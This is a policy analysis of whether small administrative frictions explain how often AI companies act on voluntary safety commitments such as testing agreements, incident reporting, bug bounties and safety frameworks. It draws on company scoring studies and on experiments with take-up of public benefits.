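# Do Small Administrative Frictions Decide Whether Voluntary AI Safety Commitments Get Used?

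## What is a voluntary AI safety commitment, and what counts as a small friction?

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a public promise by a company that develops AI to take a safety measure that no law requires. Since 2023 the largest developers have made many such promises, usually at a government's invitation. They have promised to let outsiders test their models before release, share information about dangers and incidents, reward people who report flaws, and publish what they know about the risks. To carry out each promise, the company needs a mechanism, such as a testing agreement, a reporting form or a bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws).

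A company signs a commitment once but uses a mechanism under it repeatedly. Each time, someone has to notice the occasion, find the time, get legal approval and send the required material. Uptake is the share of possible occasions on which the company uses the mechanism. Low uptake may have a large cause, such as a company that never intended to keep the commitment, or a small one, such as a form that nobody was assigned to complete. Hardly anyone has measured the small causes inside AI companies. Most of what researchers know about them comes from other fields, especially studies of people who fail to claim public benefits they qualify for.

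### The main sets of promises

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to red-team their models (attack them on purpose to find dangerous behaviour) with help from independent experts. They also agreed to work toward sharing information about risks with each other and with governments, to offer bounties, contests or prizes for disclosing weaknesses, and to publish a report on every significant new model. The commitments covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market, and the companies intended them to last until regulation on the same issues came into force. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press story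 published by PBS, pointed out that the commitments did not settle who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The law firm Slaughter and May observed that the companies would have tested their models before release anyway, and that the commitment to test gave no detail on what the tests would involve or who would run them.

Ten months later, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced a second set of commitments, with sixteen companies from several continents. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. In a safety framework, a developer sets thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explains how it will keep the risks below them. The signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model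 at all if nothing could keep its risks below the thresholds. They also promised to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to this work.

Four more companies joined later. Twelve developers had published frameworks by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for deployment, nine set capability thresholds, and eight include conditions for halting development. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six of the Seoul signatories, including Mistral AI, as having published no framework.

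The company that commits to a framework also writes it and can change it. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since September 2023. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve frameworks, found that vague wording often leaves readers unable to tell whether a developer has kept its commitments. In California, frameworks are no longer entirely voluntary. Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes beside the company texts, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one.

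The Group of Seven (G7) industrial democracies issued a code for a wider range of organisations, including universities and public bodies. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* contains eleven actions, including independent external testing, bounties for people who find weaknesses, and reporting incidents to industry, governments, civil society and academia. Its language is soft, with frequent use of "should" and "as appropriate". According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), the G7 then asked the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, to develop a way of monitoring whether organisations were applying the code. The result was the Hiroshima reporting framework, a questionnaire in which organisations describe how they manage AI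 risks.

The newest promises are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on a model's capabilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the board of directors. The accord creates no legal duty, though President Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as telling the companies to police themselves.

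### Signing and using

The accord also shows how far signing a commitment can be from using it. It set no dates, and only in December did the six signatories agree to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls by the end of January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract and naming a team, before any auditing had been done.

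The same gap exists for every mechanism, though the single act and the repeated one look different each time.

| Mechanism | What the company does once | What it does on each occasion |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | Signs an agreement with a testing body | Hands over a new model before release and deals with the findings |
| Incident reporting | Joins a forum or accepts a reporting scheme | Reports an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did |
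| Bug bounty | Opens the programme | Reads, judges and pays for an outsider's report |
| Transparency questionnaire | Endorses the code of conduct | Fills in the form, and later updates it |
| Safety framework | Publishes the document | Checks a new model against the thresholds and acts on the result |
| External audit | Hires the auditor | Gives access, answers questions, repairs what the auditor finds |

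Signatures dominate the public record because they are easy to count. For example, five companies have signed testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests developers' models. OpenAI and Anthropic had held agreements since 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs on 5 May 2026. There is only one figure for actual use. Tom's Hardware, citing the Commerce Department, reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that CAISI had completed more than 40 model assessments. This measures activity better than a list of signatories does, but calculating an uptake rate would also require the number of models that the companies could have submitted.

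An earlier British case comes closer to a rate of follow-through. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, four developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The figures don't show why. The companies may have been unwilling to show unreleased products to a government, or their legal departments may still have been arguing over terms.

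### Administrative burden, sludge and transaction costs

Three bodies of research deal with frictions of this kind, each with its own vocabulary. The most useful here comes from public administration. *Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014) defines the burden as the sum of three costs people face when dealing with the state. *Learning costs* are the effort of finding out that a programme exists, whether one qualifies and what it involves. *Compliance costs* are the effort of following its rules, such as completing forms, supplying documents and answering officials' demands. *Psychological costs* include stigma, stress and the sense of losing control over one's affairs.

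Each has a counterpart in AI. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that in August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models but did not publish it. A developer not already in talks with the government would have to make enquiries just to learn what it was volunteering for, which is a learning cost.

The Hiroshima questionnaire is a clear example of compliance cost. The OECD, which runs it, estimates that its seven sections take three to four hours to complete, "depending on the availability of information and internal coordination". The OECD also supplies a blank Word version to circulate inside the organisation, presumably because one person seldom knows all the answers. Four hours is very little for a company that spends billions on computing. Coordination probably matters more, since the estimate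 may leave out the days a draft spends waiting for comments from the security team and approval from the lawyers.

A government warning may add a psychological cost to reporting an incident. In October 2026, the US government's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to report incidents and added that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The warning may well have made silence look riskier. It may also have made an engineer with a minor near miss wonder whether reporting it would count as taking responsibility or as a confession. No one has measured which effect was larger. Psychological costs such as dread fall on a company's employees, who decide whether to start a report.

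Moynihan and colleagues drew on behavioural economics to explain why burdens that seem trivial to the officials who design them can have dramatic effects on the people who face them. People put off effort even when it would bring a larger gain later, and they overvalue the status quo. These findings concern individuals, mostly applicants for social programmes, and a company with a compliance department might be less prone to such lapses. But Bearson and Sunstein (2023) reasoned in *Take-Up* that even a fully rational agent would take learning, compliance and psychological costs into account, because they lower the net benefit of an opportunity. Biases then make these costs seem larger.

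Behavioural scientists use *sludge* to mean friction that makes it harder for people to do what they want to do. Most definitions require the friction to be excessive or unjustified, so calling something sludge is also a criticism of it. Shahab and Lades (2021), in *Sludge and transaction costs*, leave out that judgement and define sludge as the features of a choice's setting that lead people to experience costs. In a hypothetical AI case, a company extends its bug bounty for ordinary software to cover AI, as the 2023 White House commitments allow. Someone who has found a way to make a chatbot give dangerous advice opens the form and finds that it requires a software version and a line of faulty code.

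The concept of *transaction costs* is older and goes back to the economist Ronald Coase's 1937 explanation of why firms exist. These are the costs of arranging an exchange that create no value in themselves, such as finding a partner, bargaining over terms and enforcing the deal. When the US government changed its AI policy, OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their testing agreements with CAISI, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The time lawyers spent on those talks was a transaction cost because it was needed for the agreements but wasn't spent testing models. Transaction costs can also burden smaller firms more than larger ones. In the European Union's carbon market, they came to about €2.02 per tonne for smaller firms and €0.05 for larger ones, according to figures that Shahab and Lades cite. If AI commitments work the same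 way, a legal review that Google hardly notices could keep a start-up from taking part.

Moynihan and colleagues stressed that administrative burdens often serve legitimate purposes, and distinguished them from red tape, which by its usual definition serves none. Under the CAISI agreements, developers may hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), and that transfer should not be effortless. Friction can also be imposed for worse reasons. In Wisconsin, Moynihan and colleagues traced how successive governors raised or lowered the burdens of Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, in line with their politics and with little public debate. An AI company that would rather not receive flaw reports could likewise keep its bounty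 open but make its form hard to use. In that case the friction would itself be bad faith, so the two should not be treated as competing explanations.

### Three frictions: per-use cost, paperwork and unclear ownership

Administrative friction is a small burden that comes with using a mechanism but does not serve its purpose. For example, suppose experts wait two weeks for a signature on an access agreement before they can test whether a model can help someone make biological weapons. The wait is friction, but the days they spend testing are not, because testing is the mechanism's purpose.

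Three forms of friction could plausibly hold back AI commitments, and two of them overlap. *Per-use cost* is the staff time, delay and legal review that every use takes, even when the company has done it before. *Paperwork* is the forms and documents themselves, including how many questions, repetitions and attachments they contain. The two overlap because filling in a form takes staff time. Paperwork is worth treating separately because the body that receives the forms can shorten them without the company's help, whereas only the company can speed up its own legal review.

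*Unclear ownership* means that no single named person or team has all three things needed to carry out a commitment: the duty, the authority and the time. A safety team may have the duty to watch for incidents but lack the authority to send a report outside the company. A policy officer may have both but be busy with a product launch. The team that each accord signatory must form by the end of 2026 will have a formal duty, but each company will decide how much authority and time the team gets.

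### A simple model of uptake

Bearson and Sunstein's reasoning covers what happens once someone weighs a benefit against a cost. In a company, someone has to begin weighing. A simple model puts the two steps together:

**uptake = q × P(B > C)**

Here *q* is the probability that anyone takes up the occasion, *B* is the company's benefit from using the mechanism on that occasion, *C* is the cost of using it, and *P(B > C)* is the probability that the benefit exceeds the cost. Per-use cost and paperwork raise *C*, and unclear ownership lowers *q*.

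Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 100 reportable incidents in a year and someone takes up 40 per cent of them, so *q* is 0.4. The benefit of a report, measured in the staff-hours the company would willingly spend on it, varies evenly between 0 and 40, and a report takes 10 hours. A report is therefore worth filing in three cases out of four, and the company files 0.4 × 0.75 × 100 = 30 reports. Halving that time to 5 hours raises the number of reports to 35, while doubling *q* by putting someone in charge raises it to 60.

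Now suppose the company benefits less from reporting, with the benefit ranging only from 0 to 12 hours. It then files about 7 reports when each one takes 10 hours, and the ranking of the remedies reverses.

| Range of benefit (staff-hours) | Reports at first | After halving the cost | After doubling *q* instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 40 | 30 | 35 | 60 |
| 0 to 12 | about 7 | about 23 | about 13 |

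A short calculation explains the reversal. If the benefit varies evenly between 0 and some maximum *M*, and *C* is smaller than *M*, then *P(B > C)* equals 1 − *C/M*, and each hour cut from *C* adds 100 × *q/M* reports. That is one report when *M* is 40 and more than three when *M* is 12. Small frictions decide the outcome only when many reports have a benefit just below *C*. If no report had a benefit above 4 hours, halving *C* from 10 to 5 would add no reports. Even with *C* at zero, there would be only 40 reports in either row of the table, because no one takes up the other 60 incidents.

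The model treats *q* and *B* as independent, but in real companies staff surely notice a grave incident more often than a trivial one. The events that nobody takes up are therefore probably worth less than the average, and a new owner would gain less than the table implies. An experienced owner may also reduce *C*, having learned which lawyer to ask, which would increase the gain. The model also treats the company as a single actor, although the person who does the work is often not the one who benefits. Often an engineer spends an afternoon on a task that improves the firm's reputation, which is one more reason why *q* may be low even when *B* is high.

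The rival explanations for low uptake are that the company benefits little, that competitors would gain from the delay or the disclosure, that a report could be used as evidence in a lawsuit, or that the company never intended to do much after signing. Most of these lower *B*, and if *B* falls below zero, shortening the form will not help.

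## How far have companies done what they promised?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest account of what companies did after signing. It covers the 2023 White House commitments, which seven companies signed at first. Eight more joined in September 2023, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024. The researchers searched the companies' public documents for evidence that each had done what it promised. On average, they found evidence for slightly more than half of the promises. For most promises, though, they could see only whether a mechanism existed, not how often the company used it.

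### Scoring the White House commitments

The commitments include no test of whether a company has fulfilled them, so Wang and colleagues created one by dividing the text of the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, they split the commitment on outside reports of flaws into two indicators: whether the company had set up bounties, contests or prizes for disclosing weaknesses, and whether its existing bug bounty covered AI systems. They scored 16 companies on every indicator, for a total of 480 scores. They accepted only evidence from documents that the company itself had released by 31 December 2024, which ruled out leaks and press reports.

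Two of the four authors separately scored every item, backing each score with a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363 of the 480 items (75.6 per cent), and all four authors settled the rest by discussion. The paper calls this substantial agreement, but two people who scored by coin toss would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues traced many of the disagreements to ambiguous wording in the commitments.

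OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent (25 of the 30 indicators), followed by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Apple came last with 13.3 per cent (four indicators). The average score is 53.3 per cent in the published paper's results section, 54 in its abstract and 52 on the conference's abstract page. The 53.3 per cent figure matches the company-by-company scores in the longer version of the paper.

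A larger discrepancy affects the score for securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The average for this commitment is 22.9 per cent in the published results section but 17 per cent in the abstract. The difference comes from Palantir, which has all three security points in the longer version's score table but is listed in the text among eleven companies with none. With either average, this commitment had the least evidence behind it.

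### Joining a forum and sharing through it

All sixteen companies had joined a forum for sharing information, because all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Wang and colleagues found that seven (43.8 per cent) belonged to a forum whose members share information on risks. For most of the seven, this was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large AI developers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic (12.5 per cent) earned the point for sharing non-public information with government.

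The drop from sixteen to seven to two is a weak measure of how quickly good intentions fade once work begins, because even the low figures largely count memberships and agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic earned their point for having permission to share, through their 2024 testing agreements with the Safety Institute. Amazon earned the point for sharing with other companies by belonging to the Frontier Model Forum. The rate of actual sharing could be higher or lower than any of these figures.

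Later evidence has not filled the gap. The Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement in 2025 to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. In February 2026 the forum announced that members had shared such information, but it did not disclose which firms had shared it or what kinds of incident it covered, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute.

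The commitment to outside reporting of flaws scored 34.4 per cent, with eight companies at zero. Four companies had set up bounties, contests or prizes for AI weaknesses, and seven had extended an existing bug bounty to AI. A lack of public information is stronger evidence of inaction here than it is for security, because a company may have good reasons to hide how it guards its model weights, but a bounty that nobody knows about attracts no reports. Some of the zeros may reflect poor drafting. Salesforce, for instance, cited its bug bounty as proof that it had kept this commitment, but Wang and colleagues withheld the point because Salesforce had not specified that the programme covered AI systems.

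### Do cheap, one-off acts score higher?

If small frictions hold companies back, easy acts that a company performs once should be more common than demanding ones it must repeat. Wang and colleagues did not test this, but the indicator scores in the longer version allow a rough check. The division below into single and repeated acts is a matter of judgement. A bounty belongs to both groups, because opening one commits the company to handling reports.

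| Act | How often | Companies with evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Join a forum for sharing information | Once | 16 |
| Belong to a forum that shares information on risks | Once | 7 |
| Extend an existing bug bounty to AI | Once, to open it | 7 |
| Set up bounties, contests or prizes | Once, to open them | 4 |
| Describe a model's capabilities | Each model | 16 |
| Describe its limitations | Each model | 12 |
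| Red-team it with outside experts | Each model | 8 |
| Red-team it internally | Each model | 7 |
| Publish safety evaluations | Each model | 5 |
| Publish results of adversarial testing | Each model | 5 |
| Red-team it for every risk the commitment names | Each model | 2 |

The four one-time acts average 53 per cent, and the seven repeated acts average 49 per cent. This gap is small enough that it would disappear if one or two acts changed groups, so repetition predicts very little by itself.

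What companies are asked to disclose matters far more. Companies usually describe a new model in a technical report or a "model card", a short document about what it can do and how to use it. The three indicators for describing a model's capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses average 83 per cent, while the three for reporting safety evaluations, adversarial testing and risks to society average 35 per cent. A company could put all six in the same documents. Adding a section to a model card takes little extra paperwork, so paperwork is a poor explanation for a gap of almost 50 percentage points.

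More likely, companies either had not done the tests or preferred not to publish the results. Testing is work that the commitment itself requires, not an administrative friction, and the choice not to publish is a matter of incentives. Wang and colleagues made the same point about incentives when discussing the easiest indicator. They noted that every company reported its models' capabilities, and that the market rewards companies for doing so.

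The scoring limits how much we can conclude from this comparison. Some promises are too vague to score with confidence. Meta earned the point for protecting children by partnering with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Other promises did not apply to every company that made them. The commitment to mark AI-generated sound and images scored 92.2 per cent, the highest of the eight, partly because companies that make no such models received full marks. By contrast, signatories that develop few models or none lowered the score for model-weight security.

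The most serious problem is that Wang and colleagues counted silence as failure, although only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Adobe tests its image generator internally but got no credit for it, scoring zero because it had not made clear which risks the tests covered. A company that shares information privately would score the same as one that shares none.

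An earlier inquiry, in which companies could describe unpublished work, makes it less likely that gaps in what they published explain the whole pattern. On the first anniversary of the commitments, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, she too found more progress on red-teaming and watermarking than on the promises that involve outsiders (information sharing, outside reporting and public reporting). Neither inquiry can establish how much of the work was due to the commitments, because neither could compare it with what the companies would have done without them.

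### Forum members and early signatories

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4 per cent, while the ten other companies averaged 40.7 per cent. Membership may itself make commitments easier to keep. The forum publishes technical reports intended partly to help companies comply, which should make it easier to learn what a vague promise requires. It also gives members a channel for sharing information, so they do not have to negotiate one themselves.

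Part of the gap between members and non-members comes from the scoring, because membership counts toward two of the indicators. Without those two, members average 72.6 per cent and non-members 42.1, which narrows the gap only from 33.7 points to 30.5. There is a stronger reason to doubt that membership raised the scores. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, seven months before the cut-off date, and each still scored 66.7 per cent, while the best non-member, IBM, scored 53.3. That is a short time for membership to transform a company's practices. More probably, the companies that join such a forum already build the most advanced models and employ people to work on their safety.

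Companies that signed earlier also scored higher. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0 per cent and the September 2023 group 44.6 per cent. Both groups had more than fifteen months before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, the high scores partly reflect what companies were already doing.

Both gaps separate nearly the same groups of companies, because six of the seven July signatories are the six forum members. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7 per cent, below the average of the companies that signed later. One company is weak evidence, but there is no sign in the data that signing early helps a company outside the forum.

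Both comparisons are compatible with friction, which weighs less on large developers, who are also more likely to have someone whose job is to keep the commitments. But resources cannot fully explain the results. Apple had only five months between signing and the cut-off, which may explain why it came last, but Nvidia had fifteen months and reached just 50 per cent.

### The Seoul promise to publish a framework

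The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check because it had a deadline, February 2025, and a visible result. Twelve of the twenty signatories had kept it ten months after the deadline. METR lists six without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing practices instead, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

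Whether IBM and Samsung kept the promise is open to argument. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the twenty signatories as having broken it, including all three from China, which puts the rate of follow-through at 60 per cent. Counting IBM and Samsung as having kept it raises the rate to 70 per cent.

Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had still not published a framework when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, two years after the summit. Writing a first framework takes much more work than filling in a form, but two years is plenty of time for a company that wants one, and both companies could use twelve published frameworks as models. Such a long delay suggests that they gave the work low priority, more than that the procedure was awkward.

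The published frameworks vary in quality. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* calculated that a company adopting every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54 per cent, three times the current median. Of the 30 indicators in the White House scores, all but support for citizens' understanding of AI were met by at least one company. Nearly everything the assessors looked for was therefore feasible for some company, though what OpenAI can do may be out of reach for Stability AI.

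It is harder to check whether companies apply their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and Meta have substantially implemented theirs, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI are still doing so. These assessments depend heavily on what companies disclose, and the institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify their claims.

Some companies have also changed what they promised. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approach dangerous thresholds. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to safety frameworks, compares Anthropic's old and new wording. The company once committed to pausing whenever its ability to build larger models outran its ability to keep them safe. It later promised to delay as needed only while it believed it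 had a significant lead, and explained that it wanted commitments that were "still achievable in the current environment".

Paperwork cannot explain why these companies weakened their commitments, because redrafting a framework itself takes staff time and legal review. The reason they gave was competition. The changes also make uptake harder to measure, because a company that promises less will appear to keep its promises better without doing anything more.

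### Who answers when assessors ask

The two main indices of company conduct provide an unplanned test of small frictions, because each asks companies to supply information. On 20 April, the Future of Life Institute emailed a 35-question survey to nine companies for the July 2026 edition of its index, about six weeks before it stopped collecting evidence. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. For the December 2025 edition, five of eight companies answered (Fortune, 2025).

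The grades themselves are less useful as a record of uptake, because seven reviewers judged 37 indicators without fixed weights, and many of the indicators concern research, benchmarks or harms. No company scored above a C+. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored highest, as they did in the White House scores.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in May 2024. The fall exaggerates any change in behaviour because the new edition set a higher bar for several indicators and added four companies, including DeepSeek and xAI. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that submitted their own transparency reports. The assessors wrote the reports for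 the other six.

Eight companies appear in both indices. The Future of Life Institute also records which of them have filed a report under the G7's Hiroshima framework.

| Company | Answered the 2026 safety survey | Submitted its own 2025 transparency report | Filed a Hiroshima report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No |
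| Mistral | No | No | No |
| xAI | No | No | No |
| Alibaba | No | No | No (based outside the G7) |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No (based outside the G7) |

Four of the eight companies answered none of the requests, and only Anthropic and Meta answered some but not others. If the length or awkwardness of particular forms determined whether companies replied, most would show that mixed pattern. The reason the four didn't reply therefore probably lies with the companies rather than the forms. They may be indifferent to a poor grade, or they may have nobody whose job is to reply. The table is consistent with either explanation.

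xAI is the most instructive case. It had answered the safety survey before and stopped in 2026, although the questions were largely the same as in earlier editions. It had therefore already borne most of the cost of learning what the survey required. The institute also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which makes it plausible that no one was left to fill the survey in. A company that lets its safety team dwindle has, of course, also revealed something about its priorities.

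A request can nevertheless draw out information that a general promise does not. In the 2024 round of the transparency index, developers disclosed previously unpublished information relevant to an average of 16.6 indicators. They evidently had the information and no overriding objection to releasing it. The request gave someone at each company a specific task, but it also came with a public score, and this stronger incentive may explain the extra disclosure as much as the clearer assignment does.

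## How much do small costs change what people and companies do?

To separate the effect of a small friction from that of an incentive, researchers have to reduce the friction and keep the reward the same. Economists have often done this with people who qualify for public benefits but don't claim them, and occasionally with firms.

### Help with forms, clearer letters and closed offices

American students who want federal aid for college must first complete a long form, the FAFSA, which repeats many questions from the family's tax return. Bettinger, Long and colleagues (2012), in *The Role of Application Assistance and Information in College Decisions*, worked with H&R Block, a chain of tax-preparation offices. After low-income families finished their tax returns, tax preparers offered to complete the aid form for a randomly chosen group of them. Software copied the answers it could from the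 return, and the preparer asked the remaining questions. Another group received only an estimate of the aid they could get and had to fill in the form on their own.

Among high-school seniors whose parents got the help, 36 per cent completed two years of college within three years, against 28 per cent in the comparison group. Families who received only the estimate did no better than those who received nothing. The high-school group was small, so the true effect could be well above or below eight percentage points, but brief clerical help still changed a decision worth far more than the time it saved.

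Bhargava and Manoli (2015) studied a much smaller obstacle in *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits*. The earned income tax credit is a payment to low-paid workers through the US tax system, and about a quarter of those who qualify don't claim it. The IRS, the US tax authority, wrote to 35,050 Californian taxpayers who appeared to qualify for the 2009 credit but had not claimed it, even after a first reminder. Each envelope held a notice, a one-page worksheet and a stamped return envelope. Recipients only had to sign the worksheet and post it to claim the credit, which averaged $511.

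Of those who received the more complicated mailing, 14 per cent claimed. A clearer notice or a shorter worksheet raised the figure to 23 per cent, and adding the range of possible payments to the headline raised it to 31 per cent. Telling people that the worksheet took little time had no effect, nor did telling them that the penalties for mistakes were low or trying to reduce the stigma of claiming. Respondents to a separate survey already thought the worksheet was quick, which may explain why telling people so had no effect.

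In the simple model of uptake, the cost *C* here was a few minutes and the benefit *B* was usually hundreds of dollars, so nearly everyone stood to gain. The clearer letters must therefore have worked mostly by raising *q*, the chance that a person takes up the occasion at all. Paperwork that looks complicated can lower uptake even when it is quick, because people put it aside before finding out how long it takes.

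A headline that mentioned $5,657 did not consistently draw more claims than one that mentioned $3,043. Similarly, *Raising Take-up of Welfare Programs* (Leroy, 2024) found that in a national reform of French payments to low-paid workers, information raised take-up but a more generous benefit did not.

In *Take-up and Targeting*, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019) randomly divided 30,000 elderly people into three groups. All of them probably qualified for food stamps (SNAP, a US programme that helps people on low incomes buy food) but had not enrolled. Nine months later, 6 per cent of those left alone had enrolled, compared with 11 per cent of those told that they probably qualified and 18 per cent of those who were also offered help with the application. Information therefore raised enrolment by five percentage points, and the offer of help raised it by another seven.

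Unlike those experiments, which made things easier, Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, studied what happened when the US Social Security Administration made applying for disability benefits harder by closing local offices, where staff had helped people apply. The timing of the closures was effectively random, so the affected areas were probably not already in decline. Applications in the surrounding areas fell by 10 per cent and the number of new recipients by 16 per cent. Queues at neighbouring offices, which took on the work, mattered more than the extra distance.

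The closures did not filter applicants well, though economists have sometimes defended such burdens on the theory that people who really need a benefit will put up with the trouble. Deshpande and Li estimated that each zip code lost 3.3 applications and 2.6 awards per quarter. If the remaining applicants fared as well as before, nearly four in five of the lost applications would have succeeded. In the food stamp study, the people who responded to the letters and help were less ill, and due smaller benefits, than those who enrolled unprompted, so the neediest may have faced obstacles that this help did not remove. Neither study gives much reason to expect that an awkward form for reporting AI incidents would discourage only trivial reports.

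Most people still did not enrol or claim, even after the most effective of these changes. In the food-stamp experiment, 82 per cent of those offered help did not enrol within nine months. In the tax experiment, 69 per cent of those sent the most effective kind of letter left the money unclaimed. The letters went only to people who had already passed up two chances to claim, and these people were probably harder to persuade than average. But if small frictions were the whole explanation, removing them should have had a larger effect.

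### Why doing a step works better than describing it

*Take-up of Social Benefits* (Castell, Gurgand and colleagues, 2022) reports two national experiments with French job seekers. A meeting at which social services checked what people qualified for and helped them apply raised the take-up of new benefits by 31 per cent. An online simulator that calculated each person's entitlements had no effect. The meeting worked for benefits that the same office administered, because staff could start the application on the spot, but had no effect on health benefits, which people had to apply for elsewhere. If the meeting had worked mainly by informing people, take-up of health benefits should have risen too.

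Attending the meeting was also an extra step, and the job seekers who stood to gain most from it were the least likely to go.

An experiment on food stamps at H&R Block offices shows the same difference between partial and complete help. *How effective are behavioral interventions to increase the take-up of social benefits?* (Daigneault, Ouimet and colleagues, 2025), a review in the *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management*, reports that take-up rose by 18 percentage points when staff interviewed clients, filled in the application and filed it with the county, but that a lesser form of help had no significant effect.

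In Bendtsen's meta-analysis of 51 field experiments, assistance that reduced compliance demands raised take-up by an average of 8.31 percentage points, and information that reduced learning demands raised it by 3.39. The effects on applications were about twice as large as the effects on benefits received, so anyone who judges a simpler form by the number of applications will tend to overestimate how well it works.

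Daigneault and colleagues reviewed 93 interventions from 35 experiments and found a less consistent pattern. The programmes and interventions differed too much to average, so they counted how many tests produced a statistically significant increase. The table adds their counts for applications to those for take-up.

| What the intervention provided | Tests | Significant increases |
|---|---|---|
| Information, presented in a new way | 23 | 14 |
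| Assistance only | 15 | 9 |
| Information and assistance | 12 | 5 |
| Information only | 18 | 6 |
| A new presentation only | 28 | 9 |
| Information, a new presentation and assistance | 30 | 9 |

Assistance alone succeeded in 60 per cent of tests and information alone in 33 per cent, which agrees with Bendtsen. But the fullest package, in the last row, did worst, probably because "assistance" was defined loosely. Thirteen of those 30 tests come from a single project on the tax credit, in which help could be just a link in a text message. The recipient still had to follow the link, find the right person and do what that person asked.

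The evidence for removing steps is also weaker than it looks from the averages. Only two of the 93 interventions addressed compliance costs alone. Most of the others provided both help and information, so researchers can seldom tell how much each contributed.

Still, removing steps should raise completion more than sending a message does. Suppose a claim takes five steps and 80 per cent of the people who reach each step complete it. Then 33 per cent finish the claim (0.8 to the power of five). A message that raises completion of the first step to 90 per cent brings the total to 37 per cent. Removing one step brings it to 41 per cent, and removing three brings it to 64 per cent.

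Procrastination adds to the effect. As Bearson and Sunstein explained, people bear the costs of applying at once and receive the benefit later, and they tend to give extra weight to the present. The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin worked out the consequences in 1999. In a simplified version, a person values anything that happens after today at a fraction *β* of its full worth. A task costs *C*, and each day of delay costs *d*. Doing the task today costs *C*. Leaving it until tomorrow seems, from today, to cost only *β(C + d)*. The person therefore puts the task off whenever

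**C > βd / (1 − β)**

If *β* is 0.8, the threshold is four times *d*. Someone who loses the equivalent of half an hour by waiting another day has a threshold of two hours, so they will do a one-hour task at once and put off a three-hour one. They face the same choice the next day, and if they don't foresee this, they may never do the three-hour task.

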